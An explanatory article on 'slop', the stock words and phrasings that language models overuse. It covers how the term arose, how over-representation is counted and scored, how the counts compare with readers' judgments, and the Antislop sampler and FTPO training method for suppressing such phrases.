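# "Slop" as a name for overused phrasings in language model writing, and the work to remove them

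## What "slop" means to people who build and test open models

People who build, tune and test open-weight language models use "slop" to mean the words, names and sentence patterns that appear far more often in a model's writing than in human writing. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some of the people who work on these models are researchers, and many are hobbyists who want them for fiction and role-play. Their definition of slop is narrower than the popular one, which covers any low-quality content mass-produced with AI.

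Overused words are the most familiar case. In 2024, according to Fast Company Middle East, it was hard to talk to ChatGPT without meeting "delve", a word most Americans seldom use. The documentation of *slop-guard*, a program that checks drafts for such habits, lists both "delve" and "tapestry" as examples. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding and suppressing overused patterns, gives "Elara" and "Kael" as recurring character names in fiction. The same stories are full of stock phrases, such as "voice barely above a whisper" and "a profound sense" of something. Sentence structures also recur with different words, above all "it's not X, it's Y". *slop-guard* also checks for lists of three and for runs of sentences of about the same length. Paech and colleagues drew their list of patterns from creative writing, and they warn that professional prose would yield a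 different one.

None of these is a mistake. tropes.fyi's *AI Writing Tropes to Avoid*, a list for pasting into a chatbot's instructions, says that "it's not X, it's Y" can work once, but that using it ten times in one blog post insults the reader. Most slop is harder to notice, because the repetition is spread across texts that nobody would normally read side by side. Paech and colleagues gave 96 writing prompts to a small model from the French company Mistral. The answers contained "eyes never leaving" 102 times and "voice barely whisper" (the phrase with its most common words removed) 62 times. A reader has to see many of these stories to notice that the phrases are more than ordinary clichés.

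Whether a phrase counts as slop depends on how much more often it appears in model text than in human writing. Researchers measure this with an over-representation ratio, which is a pattern's frequency in model text divided by its frequency in human text. Frequency alone is not enough, since "said" is very common in fiction and readers don't mind it.

### Other uses of the word

Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both chose "slop", meaning junk content, as their word of the year for 2025. Merriam-Webster defines it as "digital content of low quality", usually made in quantity with AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Merriam-Webster's Word of the Year for 2025 Is 'Slop'*. That definition covers images and video as well as text. Model builders use the word for overused phrases, which can appear even in a single, otherwise good piece of writing. The two senses overlap in practice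 because the same models produce both, and readers have learned to treat the phrases as a sign of junk. Simon Willison, who did much to spread "slop" as a name for junk content, calls the phrases "clichés" in *LLM cliché highlighter* (2026).

An older fault, looping, is also easy to confuse with slop. A looping model repeats the same sentence again and again within a single text. Hobbyists treat this with DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), a setting that penalises any sequence of words already present in the text. Paech and colleagues point out that DRY cannot catch a phrase that occurs once in each of a thousand separate stories. It may also increase slop. In *UnslopNemo v1*, the pseudonymous hobbyist TheDrummer describes a role-play model they tuned and remarks that DRY "surprisingly brought up the slop". That is one person's impression of one model, but it fits the distinction between looping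 and slop, because a model that cannot repeat the phrase it has just used may move on to another stock phrase.

Programmers and researchers also use "slop" for work that looks competent but is worthless, such as a patch that fixes nothing or a proof with a gap. The fault is in the thinking, and it can occur in prose that contains no stock phrases.

Slop in the builders' sense is a property of a body of output, and one story is not enough to show it. Suppose a well-plotted, well-observed story has a heroine named Elara. A program with a list of slop will flag the name, but the name does not make the story worse, and nobody could tell from this one text whether its author, human or machine, has a habit of using it. In *SlopScoreTool*, lemon07r makes a similar reservation about a program that reproduces the slop score of EQ-Bench, a set of tests for language models. The score measures how densely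 a text contains listed patterns, and lemon07r says it is "not a measure of writing quality".

The other case is an article with no substance, such as six hundred words of generalities on leadership, that contains none of the listed phrases. If somebody produced it in bulk with AI, it is slop by the dictionary definition, but not necessarily by the builders'. In the documentation for *platitude*, another checking program, vladzima takes a view that would object to the builders' definition. On this view, slop lies in "rhetorical shape", so a word list misses every paraphrase of an empty rhetorical move and also flags human writers who use the same move to say something real.

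Part of that objection concerns emptiness, which is a separate fault, but the rest is fair. A list is only a way to measure slop, so a rhetorical move that models overuse is slop even if no list includes it. Paech and colleagues acknowledge that people also use the word loosely for themes and styles, and their paper counts words and short phrases because those are easier to extract. A count of zero may therefore mean that the text is clean, or that the list is too short to catch the slop in it.

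### How a model arrives at a word

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. In an example from Paech and colleagues, "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic". At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total for all tokens. A token whose logit is two points higher than another's is about seven times as likely. The program then samples, or draws at random, one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

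Suppose a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", and the next token has invented logits of 5 for "Elara", 3 for "Nadia" and 2 for "Freya", where each name is one token and all other tokens are negligible. The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Users often remove unlikely tokens before sampling. One common rule, min-p, which the llm-samplers documentation describes, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's, then rescales the rest. With a fraction of one tenth, the cut-off is 8.4%, so "Freya" is removed and "Elara" rises to 88%. The sampling works correctly and Elara is a perfectly good name for a princess, but about 88 out of a hundred stories will use it.

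Users can loosen this by raising the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the conversion to probabilities. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 make them less even. Raising the temperature only helps if the alternatives already have reasonable scores. The essay *mode collapse* describes a wider condition, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few typical answers where many would be acceptable, and lists "AI slop" as one way the resulting text can sound.

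Training shapes the logits in several stages. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers then usually tune it on sample conversations, and after that on people's preferences.

The best-known method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers like those that score well. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

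Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't use the separate reward model. It needs pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and a frozen copy of the model as a reference. For each text, it divides the probability that the model in training assigns by the probability that the frozen copy assigns, then takes the logarithm. Training pushes this figure for the preferred text above that for the rejected one.

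A setting called beta controls how closely the model must stay to its frozen copy. Paech and colleagues describe it as a coarse tool because a high value hinders learning, while a low one lets the model drift far enough to damage its output. DPO also optimizes only the gap between the two figures, so the gap can widen while the preferred text becomes less likely. The same paper lists this among the method's known failures.

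### From "GPT-isms" to "slop"

In November 2023, before the name "slop" caught on, people who ran open models on their own computers were complaining about "GPT-isms", the phrases and predictable layout that they knew from ChatGPT and were now finding in models from other makers. They blamed the training data, because many people had tuned open models on text written by GPT models.

Hobbyists checked for this by giving a model the words "As an AI" and looking at the probability that the next token was "language". They reported a probability close to 100% for newer models such as Meta's Llama 2, and near zero for the original Llama. Volunteers also compiled shared lists of GPT-isms so that anyone preparing a training set could find and delete examples containing them.

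By the middle of 2024 the same circles were using "slop". In *Excellent. Some feedback*, a comment that was online by 19 July of that year, aaronday3 welcomed a role-play model as a relief from "GPT slopped Assistant models", without explaining the term. TheDrummer used it as a verb, writing of the training data for UnslopNemo v1, "I unslopped roughly 80% of my RP dataset" ("RP" is role-play). The work targeted dozens of phrases. Many are sexually explicit, and the tamer ones include "testament", "shiver down" and "barely above a whisper". That description has no date, but TheDrummer (2024) uploaded the files of the next version, *UnslopNemo-12B-v2*, on 9 September 2024. In TheDrummer's *Feedback* thread, which was online by mid-October, a user begged for an end to "testament" and "bustling". The same user had tried tuning on cleaned data and found that a filter for the phrases was still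 triggered at least 20% of the time.

For a while, people used both the older name, "GPTisms", and the newer one, "slop". In September 2024, one hobbyist's ranking of models had a column headed "SLOP" and a remark about ChatGPT's "GPTisms". *SLOP_Detector*, an undated program, searches text for "GPTisms" and reports a slop score. Its developer, SicariusSicariiStuff, writes that SLOP "is now the acronym for Superfluous Language Overuse Pattern". The "now" suggests that the word came before the expansion.

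The usage probably took hold here because someone who role-plays with one model every evening reads enough of its replies to notice repetition that a casual user misses. Hobbyists also built remedies. The bibliography of *Antislop* traces two sampling methods to code that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann contributed in 2024 to a popular program for running models at home. He contributed DRY in May and XTC ("Exclude Top Choices"), billed as a method that "breaks writing clichés", in September.

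It is unknown who first used "slop" for the writing habit. The junk-content sense is documented earlier. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* dates references to "AI slop" to at least 2022. The Star's *First came spam. Now, with AI, we've got slop* (2024) says the term spread among commenters on 4chan, Hacker News and YouTube, and quotes Willison as thinking he had come to it "quite late". Language Log's *Ask LLOG* cites a Wiktionary entry suggesting that the slang may have been shortened from an antisemitic term coined on 4chan in 2016. Given those dates, the model builders may well have borrowed the junk-content sense and narrowed it, but they could also have taken the word from ordinary English, where "slop" had long meant poor stuff.

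Much of the later work on measuring slop comes from Sam Paech, an independent developer and first author on the *Antislop* paper. Paech published EQ-Bench in 2023 as a test of emotional intelligence in language models. It now also covers creative writing. An LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' work) marks the stories, and a separate slop score counts stock phrases.

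## Counting overused phrases, and checking the counts against readers

The over-representation ratio is the basic measure of slop. Paech and colleagues write it as

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

where f is the frequency of the pattern p. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the pattern exactly as often as people do.

A pattern that people almost never write can get an enormous ratio, because the ratio divides by the human frequency. Suppose a model writes two million words of fiction and uses one name 2,000 times, or 1,000 times per million words. The name appears twice in a collection of 100 million words written by people, or 0.02 times per million. The ratio is 50,000, but one more human use would cut it to about 33,000, so the exact figure is unreliable. Now suppose the same model writes "whispered" 3,000 times per million words and people write it 1,000 times. The ratio is only 3,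 but the model uses "whispered" 2,000 more times per million words than people do, which is twice the excess for the name. A pattern with a high ratio is typical of the model, but a reader may still see it less often than an overused ordinary word.

Paech and colleagues ran the count on 2,000 stories by gemma-3-12b, a small open-weight model from Google. The count leaves out the most common words, so "heart hammered ribs" stands for wordings such as "his heart hammered against his ribs".

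| Word or phrase | Times the human rate |
|---|---|
| elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

The figure for "elara" is so large partly because the name almost never appears in human text. People write "It's not X, it's Y" fairly often, so its ratio reaches only 6.3 in some models, although it is one of the habits readers complain about most.

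### Fingerprints and family trees

Counts from one model cannot show which habits are peculiar to it, so Paech and colleagues compared the slop fingerprints of 67 models. A fingerprint lists the 120 words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases that are most over-represented in a model's writing. Each must appear in responses to at least three different prompts, so that a character's name repeated in one long story does not make the list. Paech and colleagues also used the fingerprints as the starting point for the banlists in their suppression experiments.

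The fingerprints overlap heavily. "Flickered" is on the word lists of 66 of the 67 models (98.5%), and "flicker" and "flickering" are each on more than 90% of the lists. Phrases vary more. The most widely shared, "voice barely whisper", is on 68.7% of the lists, and "air thick scent" is on just under half. "Elara", the best-known slop name, is not among the twenty most widely shared words.

Models share habits, but their remaining differences are regular enough to sort them by maker. Paech and colleagues measure how differently the same patterns rank on each pair of models' lists, join the closest pair, and repeat until all the models are in one branching diagram. Models from the same family tend to end up close together. Paech's toolkit also uses a second method, taken from biology. According to SourcePulse's *slop-forensics*, the program treats each model as a species and each slop term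 as a genetic trait. It then uses PHYLIP, a package for working out evolutionary trees, to look for the tree that explains the traits with the fewest changes.

These trees show which models resemble each other, but they don't show why. Two models might sit on neighbouring branches because one learned from the other's output or because both makers used similar data.

### The choice of human text

The counts depend on the human writing used for comparison, and Paech and colleagues are inconsistent in what they use. They take the human frequency of single words from wordfreq, a software library that covers text in general. For phrases they use fiction from Reddit and from the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. The ratios for single words therefore compare the models' stories with human writing in general rather than with human fiction.

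This probably pushes some words up the lists for reasons unrelated to AI. "Muttered", "grinned", "nodded" and "whispered" are each on more than two-thirds of the lists, and all four are storytelling words. If, to use invented numbers, "muttered" appears 100 times per million words in novels and 5 times in general text, a model that matches novelists exactly will get a ratio of 20. This effect is inferred from the choice of baseline, and a recount against fiction alone would settle whether it occurs. Even a twentyfold difference between genres would explain very little of the ratio of 2,882 for "shimmered".

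The phrase counts are more reliable but still limited, because out-of-copyright books are mostly old and rarely contain clichés that spread in recent decades. The Reddit stories partly make up for this.

The prompts may also affect which words make the lists. "Containment" is on 77.6% of the word lists and "addendum" on 74.6%, and neither sounds like a verbal habit. A likely explanation is that several prompts invite mock case files about captured monsters, a popular form of online fiction. Requiring a word to appear in responses to three prompts excludes a name from a single story, but not the vocabulary of a theme that several prompts share.

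### The EQ-Bench slop score

EQ-Bench's slop score turns such counts into one number from 0 to 100. lemon07r, whose program reproduces Paech's code, gives three components and their weights:

- words from a fixed list of slop words, per thousand words of text (60%)
- contrasts of the "not X, but Y" family, per thousand characters (25%)
- three-word phrases from a fixed list, per thousand words (15%)

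*Output-Space Search* (2026), which uses the score to measure stereotyped prose, gives the same weights. According to the paper, the original finds the contrasts by picking out candidates with a set of text patterns and then checking the parts of speech. lemon07r's version uses only the text patterns.

Before adding the components together, the program rescales each rate against the models on EQ-Bench's leaderboard, so that the cleanest models are near 0 and the worst near 1. A text's score of 70 is therefore relative to those models, and Paech could change it by recalibrating.

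The sample report in lemon07r's documentation shows the effect of this on a short text, a 180-word passage that scores 68.9. The rates imply that the passage contains four listed words, three contrasts and one listed phrase. The four words add 28.9 points out of a possible 60, the three contrasts add all 25 available points, and the single phrase is enough to earn all 15. lemon07r warns that scores become unstable below about 100 words, but this example suggests caution at 180 words too.

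Human writing scores about 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 20, according to skills.sh's *slop-score* (2026), the instructions for another program that counts the same features. GPT-4o scores in the upper 40s and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the upper 70s. All three models now have successors, so these scores don't show how current models would score.

The slop score has no part in EQ-Bench's creative writing ranking. It only appears beside the ranking, as a separate column.

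### Counts outside fiction

In the best-known count of this kind, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words whose use had jumped beyond what earlier years would predict. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of those that rose in 2024, including rarer words such as "delves", "underscores" and "showcasing", and common ones such as "crucial" and "potential".

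According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such habits, Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. If, for example, earlier trends predict that 2% of abstracts will contain one of a group of marker words, and 10% do, the method estimates that models processed at least 8%. This is a minimum because the method doesn't count processed abstracts that contain no marker words. Wu and colleagues point out that the estimate describes the abstracts as a whole and cannot show who wrote any particular one.

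This count compares human-signed text with earlier human-signed text, so it measures how far the habit has spread into published writing. It also describes only one point in time. The paper on students' writing cites a 2025 finding that two OpenAI models used "tapestry", "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, tested eighteen newer models on 112 everyday writing tasks and collected 19,928 emails, essays, social posts and chat messages. In all four genres, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. The two studies covered different genres, so their results do not prove that models stopped overusing these words, but a list of overused words from 2024 is clearly a poor way to detect slop in an email from 2026.

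The em dash is the exception, since every model in SlopBench used it far more than the human writers did. The lowest rate for any model in any genre was twelve times the highest human rate. Part of that gap may come from the human texts, which include old company emails, tweets and chat messages by people who seldom typed em dashes.

SlopBench also shows how much a combined score depends on its weights. Roongta and colleagues combine excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock constructions into one score. With their weights, Kimi K2.6 is cleanest at 21.1 and Mistral Large is worst at 40.6. When they redrew the weights at random 500 times, Mistral Large stayed worst in 97% of the draws, but Kimi stayed cleanest in only 58%, and no draw reproduced the full ranking. Their website uses a different formula, which includes visitors' votes. Muse Spark 1.1 ranks cleanest there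 but seventeenth of eighteen in the paper.

### Whether readers dislike what the counts find

An accurate count can still pick out things that bother nobody. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 readers with backgrounds in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven repetition and seven factual errors. The team used the answers to draw up a guide to seven faults: low density of information, irrelevance, factual error, bias, and problems with structure, coherence or tone. Repetition and the use of templates fall under structure.

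Professional copy-editors then worked through material from 150 news articles, some by people and some by models, and 100 short answers to search queries. They first judged whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the passages that showed any of the seven faults. Three of the editors did the main round, and all three read 45 of the articles and 10 of the answers.

The annotators hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs of annotators. A second statistic, which is better suited to cases where one label is rare, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. The annotators agreed much more on which passages were faulty. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the highlighted passages overlapped with the other annotator's. Texts with more highlights were also more likely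 to be labeled slop, so the labels were not arbitrary. The annotators seem to have seen many of the same faults but set different thresholds for calling a text slop.

All seven faults predicted the label across the whole set. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor, followed by low density and tone. Structure mattered most in the short answers. When Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the label automatically, measures of sentence structure did better than measures of vocabulary, but both were weak. The better of two statistical models scored 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5.

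This is evidence against using a word count in place of a reader's judgment, but weaker evidence against the counts themselves. The copy-editors were judging slop in the wider sense of poor, empty text, and none of the material was fiction. They also judged each text separately, so a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand stories would have looked harmless.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of 19 models, checked its count against human judgment. Reviewers confirmed as slop 94% of the 80 opening lines that the count ranked highest in English and Spanish. The rest were conventions of the genre, such as "once upon a time". This suggests that the count is good at finding stock phrases, but it doesn't show how much ordinary readers mind them.

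Roongta and colleagues tested the ranking by showing visitors to their website two answers to the same task and asking which was sloppier. They recorded 142 to 181 comparisons per model, and the votes were too noisy to confirm or contradict the ranking. More votes might not have helped much, since people's tastes in model output differ widely. They cite a study of 115 voters on a site where users compare chatbots. On average, the correlation between a voter's own ranking and the combined ranking was almost zero (0.04) by one ranking method and 0.43 by another.

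### Language models as judges of writing

Human readers are slow and expensive, so much of the field, including EQ-Bench's creative writing test, relies on LLM judges. Qiita's *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* (roughly, "What is Creative Writing v3?") explains the procedure in Japanese. A model answers 32 prompts three times each. The prompts cover known weaknesses, such as humour, romance and unusual narrators. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each piece against a list of criteria, which gives the model a provisional rank. The judge then compares the model's pieces with those of models ranked nearby, and decides which is better on each criterion and by how much. The pieces are cut to 4,000 characters so that longer ones have no advantage. The results are used to calculate a rating like those in chess. Avoiding clichés is one of the nine criteria, so slop can affect the ranking, but only if the judge notices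 it.

Language models may not identify slop the way human readers do. Shaib and colleagues gave three models the same guide as their copy-editors. GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about a third for the copy-editors, and its agreement with them was no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did no better. The copy-editors barely agreed with one another, so no model could have agreed closely with them, but the models also missed most of what the copy-editors had flagged.

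Choosing the better of two stories is easier, and automatic judges do better at it. LitBench, which tests judges of creative writing against human preferences, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its pairs are stories from Reddit, so a judge could do well on them and still overrate the ornate prose that models produce.

Surge AI reports that weakness in an undated article on its own benchmark, Hemingway-bench, which says that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". One example prompt asked for a short story about leaving high school for college. Several human judges unanimously preferred a plain story by Gemini 3 Flash to a rival with four metaphors in its first five sentences. EQ-Bench's judge scored the rival higher on seven of nine criteria, including the avoidance of clichés. It scored Gemini's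 story higher only for avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload".

The example is persuasive, but the percentage is much less so. Surge gives no sample size, and "as little as" suggests that the figure is the lowest of several results. The company also sells human evaluation, so it gains if people distrust automatic judges. Its article describes a judge built on Claude 3.7, an older model than the one in Qiita's account. Hemingway-bench itself, however, rests on more than 5,000 blind comparisons by professional writers. None of this affects the slop score, which counts words such as "tapestry" and doesn't use a judge.

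Paech concedes much of the criticism in notes on EQ-Bench that Qiita quotes and summarises. Paech warns that the judge "has its own taste & biases" and may favour both its own writing and the phrases that the slop score counts. Paech has also worked on measuring how reliable judges are. An older EQ-Bench page, *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, describes Judgemark, a test in which a candidate judge scores stories by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria.

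## Experiments that suppress overused phrases

Paech and colleagues tested two methods that use a list of a model's overused phrases to remove them from its writing. The Antislop Sampler suppresses the phrases while the model writes, without changing the model. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) retrains the model to use them less often.

### Simpler methods and their problems

The crudest method bans tokens by subtracting so much from a token's logit that the model practically never picks it. But many slop words are longer than one token. To ban "catatonic", a user has to ban its first token, "cat", which blocks every other word that starts with that token. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns in gemma-3-12b this way, the score GPT-5 gave the model's writing fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

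Another option is to ask the model to avoid the words. Paech and colleagues warn that this can backfire, citing *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024). That study told models to avoid a topic in conversations designed to bring it up. The instruction slightly raised the share of replies that mentioned the topic for OpenHermes-7B, a small open model, from 33% to 36%, but cut it from 33% to 13% for GPT-4, the strongest model tested.

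Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied when such instructions fail. Rana gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples where the word's probability was initially below 20%, and in 44% where it was at least 80%. In most failures the instruction lowered the word's probability too little, but in 27% it raised the probability. This is a problem for removing slop, because the words on a banlist are often ones to which the model gives a high probability. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, also found that forbidden concepts rebound right after the instruction, and more strongly when a longer passage follows it.

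Prompt instructions still help somewhat. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) reports that a single line in the prompt cut the "not X, but Y" construction in Italian by half to nearly three-quarters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that a general request to avoid clichéd names did not help, but listing the model's 20 most common names as ones to avoid reduced repetition. The models then repeated other names, many of them invented. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

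Two samplers from 2024 directly change token probabilities. One of them, XTC, removes the most likely tokens at a given step, whether or not they are overused. It can remove a good word, and it misses slop that is never the model's top choice. For example, a name that a model uses in one story out of twenty may be far too common without ever being the most likely token.

DRY, the setting that discourages looping, subtracts λβ^(n−L) from the logit of any token that would continue a repetition. Here n is the length of the repeated stretch, L is the length the user allows, and λ and β set the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows quickly as the repeated stretch gets longer.

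In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), Weidmann, Roush and colleagues tested DRY on three small models and 16,566 texts. DRY cut the share of tokens that continued an earlier sequence of at least four tokens by 47%, from 12.4% to 6.5%. Changing the logits equally often without looking for repeated sequences had no measurable effect. In a blind study of 600 pairs of texts, annotators judged DRY better than the untreated model at avoiding loops 48% of the time and worse 7% of the time. These results are good evidence that DRY reduces looping, but they have little bearing on slop, which builds up across separate texts.

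### The Antislop Sampler

The Antislop Sampler starts from a banlist, which Paech and colleagues compile by comparing the model's writing with human text. It then works as follows:

1. As the model writes, the program records each token and the scores of the alternatives, and searches the text for banned patterns.
2. When a complete pattern has appeared, the program goes back to the pattern's first token.
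3. It lowers the probability of that token.
4. It removes unlikely candidates with the min-p rule and draws again.
5. If the same token comes up again, the program lets the pattern stand and ignores it at that position from then on, to avoid going round in circles.

Since the program waits for the whole pattern, the model can still use "cat" in other words. The new probability in step 3 is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

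where s is the ban strength, a number from 0 to 1 that the user sets. At 0 nothing changes. At 1 the probability shrinks by a factor of ten billion, which is a complete ban for practical purposes. Paech and colleagues call anything in between a soft ban.

In their example of the soft ban, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banlist. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural", the next most likely candidate, 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099. "Mural" has only about a twentieth of that probability, so a min-p fraction of a tenth excludes it and leaves "Tapestry" as the only candidate, which is the right outcome for an essay about tapestries.

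"Mural" becomes eligible under the min-p rule when s is above about 0.23, because 0.0005 is then at least a tenth of 0.99 × 10^(−10s). The two words are equally likely at s ≈ 0.33, and above about 0.43 the rule removes "Tapestry" instead.

A soft ban has much more effect where the model has good alternatives. The invented princess from earlier had "Elara" at 84%, "Nadia" at 11% and "Freya" at 4%. At s = 0.2, "Elara" falls to 0.8%, which is less than a tenth of Nadia's 11%, so the min-p rule removes it. The model then writes "Nadia" in about 73% of its stories, making it nearly as overused as "Elara" was, and "Freya" in the rest.

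In the paper's tests on gemma-3-12b, the sampler removed every banned pattern, and the writing scored slightly higher than the untreated model's. The sampler also accepts regular expressions, which are search patterns with variable parts, and used them to eliminate "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of qwen3-4b, another small open model. To test the soft ban, Paech and colleagues asked for short stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. At s = 0.4, the sampler allowed the requested phrases but still suppressed about 90% of banned patterns in ordinary writing.

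With 1,000 banned patterns, the sampler cut throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by 69%. With 8,000, it cut throughput by 96%, so the same amount of text takes about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, because few users need such long lists and a better-integrated version would waste less work. Even so, a slowdown this large is a strong reason to train the model to avoid these patterns instead.

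### Final Token Preference Optimization

FTPO uses the sampler to produce its training data. Each time the sampler backtracks, it saves the text up to that point, the rejected token that began the banned pattern, and the alternatives that passed the min-p rule. In the paper's example, the text ends with "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". FTPO trains the model only on the choice of the next token at that point.

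The model gives "Elara" a higher logit than the alternatives. Reversing that order takes a large change in the logits, which can ruin a model. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, therefore has three parts. In the formulas, y[j] is the logit of token j in the model during training, and y_ref[j] is its logit in the original model.

The first part is the preference loss, which raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one. For a chosen token c and the rejected token r, the gap is Δ_c = y[c] − y[r], and

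L_pref = Σ w_c · log(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

where both sums run over the chosen tokens. The margin m is the lead that a chosen token has to reach, and its default is 2. The weight w_c equals (m − Δ_c)/m, cut off so that it stays between 0 and 1.

If "Elara" has a logit of 5 and "Nadia" 3, the gap is −2, the weight is 1 and the logarithm is about 4, so training pushes strongly toward "Nadia". If training puts "Nadia" ahead by 1, the weight falls to 0.5 and the logarithm to 1.3. When the lead reaches the margin of 2, the weight is zero and "Nadia" drops out of the preference loss, which keeps training from driving the two logits ever further apart.

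The preference loss depends only on the gap, so it would also shrink if both logits fell and "Elara" simply fell further. The second part guards against this by holding the chosen and rejected tokens near their original logits:

L_target = (1/|T|) Σ max(|y[j] − y_ref[j]| − τ, 0)²

T is the set of chosen and rejected tokens, and |T| is its size. Each token can move by up to τ (0.5 in the published settings) without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

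The third part covers N, the rest of the vocabulary, and allows no free movement:

L_nontarget = (1/|N|) Σ (y[j] − y_ref[j])²

It prevents a lesson about princesses' names from changing how the model uses thousands of unrelated words. The total is

L = L_pref + λ_target · L_target + λ_nontarget · L_nontarget

with weights of 0.05 and 0.4 in the published settings.

Both penalties apply to logits rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to 1. Lowering the probability of "Elara" therefore raises the probability of everything else. A penalty on probabilities would also penalize those increases, adjusting unrelated tokens to correct them.

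Paech and colleagues tested two of these safeguards by weakening them one at a time on gemma-3-12b. They stopped training once the model preferred the chosen tokens in 95% of cases, or when the data ran out.

| Training run | Writing quality (of 100) | Banned patterns suppressed | Average change in chosen logits | Change in rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.8 | – | – | – |
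| Default settings | 67.9 | 84.5% | +1.2 | −3.9 |
| Without margin clipping | 19.6 | 98.2% | +1.5 | −7.0 |
| Without the target penalty | 39.7 | 94.5% | −2.9 | −8.3 |
| Target penalty eight times as strong | 69.7 | 55.9% | +1.2 | −1.5 |

Without margin clipping (implemented by setting the margin to 16), the model collapsed into repeating single words. Without the target penalty, the chosen logits fell along with the rejected one, as one might expect from the formula. The paper's text reports a 71% drop in quality for this second run, but its table lists 42%; the 71% figure belongs to the run without margin clipping. The strong penalty preserved the quality of the writing but left almost half of the slop in place. No run omitted the third part of the loss function, so its contribution is untested.

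### Results on three models

For the main comparison, Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with FTPO and with DPO on the same examples, though DPO can use only one chosen token per example. GPT-5 graded the writing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Patterns on the banlist | Suppressed | Writing quality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 67.8 | 0.590 |
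| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 0.559 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 0.565 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 0.592 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 0.541 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 0.549 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 0.571 |

FTPO's lead in suppression shrinks as the list grows, to only two points at 8,000 patterns. The two methods differ more in writing quality, where FTPO stays within about one point of the untrained model at every list size and DPO loses between 5 and 13 points. In a separate test with stories of about 30,000 tokens, DPO's score fell from 51.3 to as low as 26.9, while FTPO's stayed between 47.5 and 52.3. FTPO also kept vocabulary variety within about 5% of its original level.

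The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO because these runs used a beta of 0.1, which only weakly penalizes drift from the original model. In another experiment with 1,000 patterns, Paech and colleagues raised beta to 1.0. DPO then lost less than 1% in quality but suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

Paech and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. In their abstract, they report that FTPO reduces slop by 90% and maintains or improves performance on tests such as MMLU. In the full results, however, MMLU fell by about three percentage points with 2,000 patterns and by two and a half with 4,000, but not at all with 8,000. Strangely, the longest list did the least harm. The order was the same with DPO, so the cause may lie in the training examples that the two methods shared.

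The 90% reduction didn't hold for every model. Mistral Small reached 89% with 1,000 patterns, but Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the three, reached only 66%. Llama tended to become repetitive during this kind of training, so Paech and colleagues changed only its final layer, which lowered that risk but also suppressed the patterns less.

### What takes the place of the banned phrases

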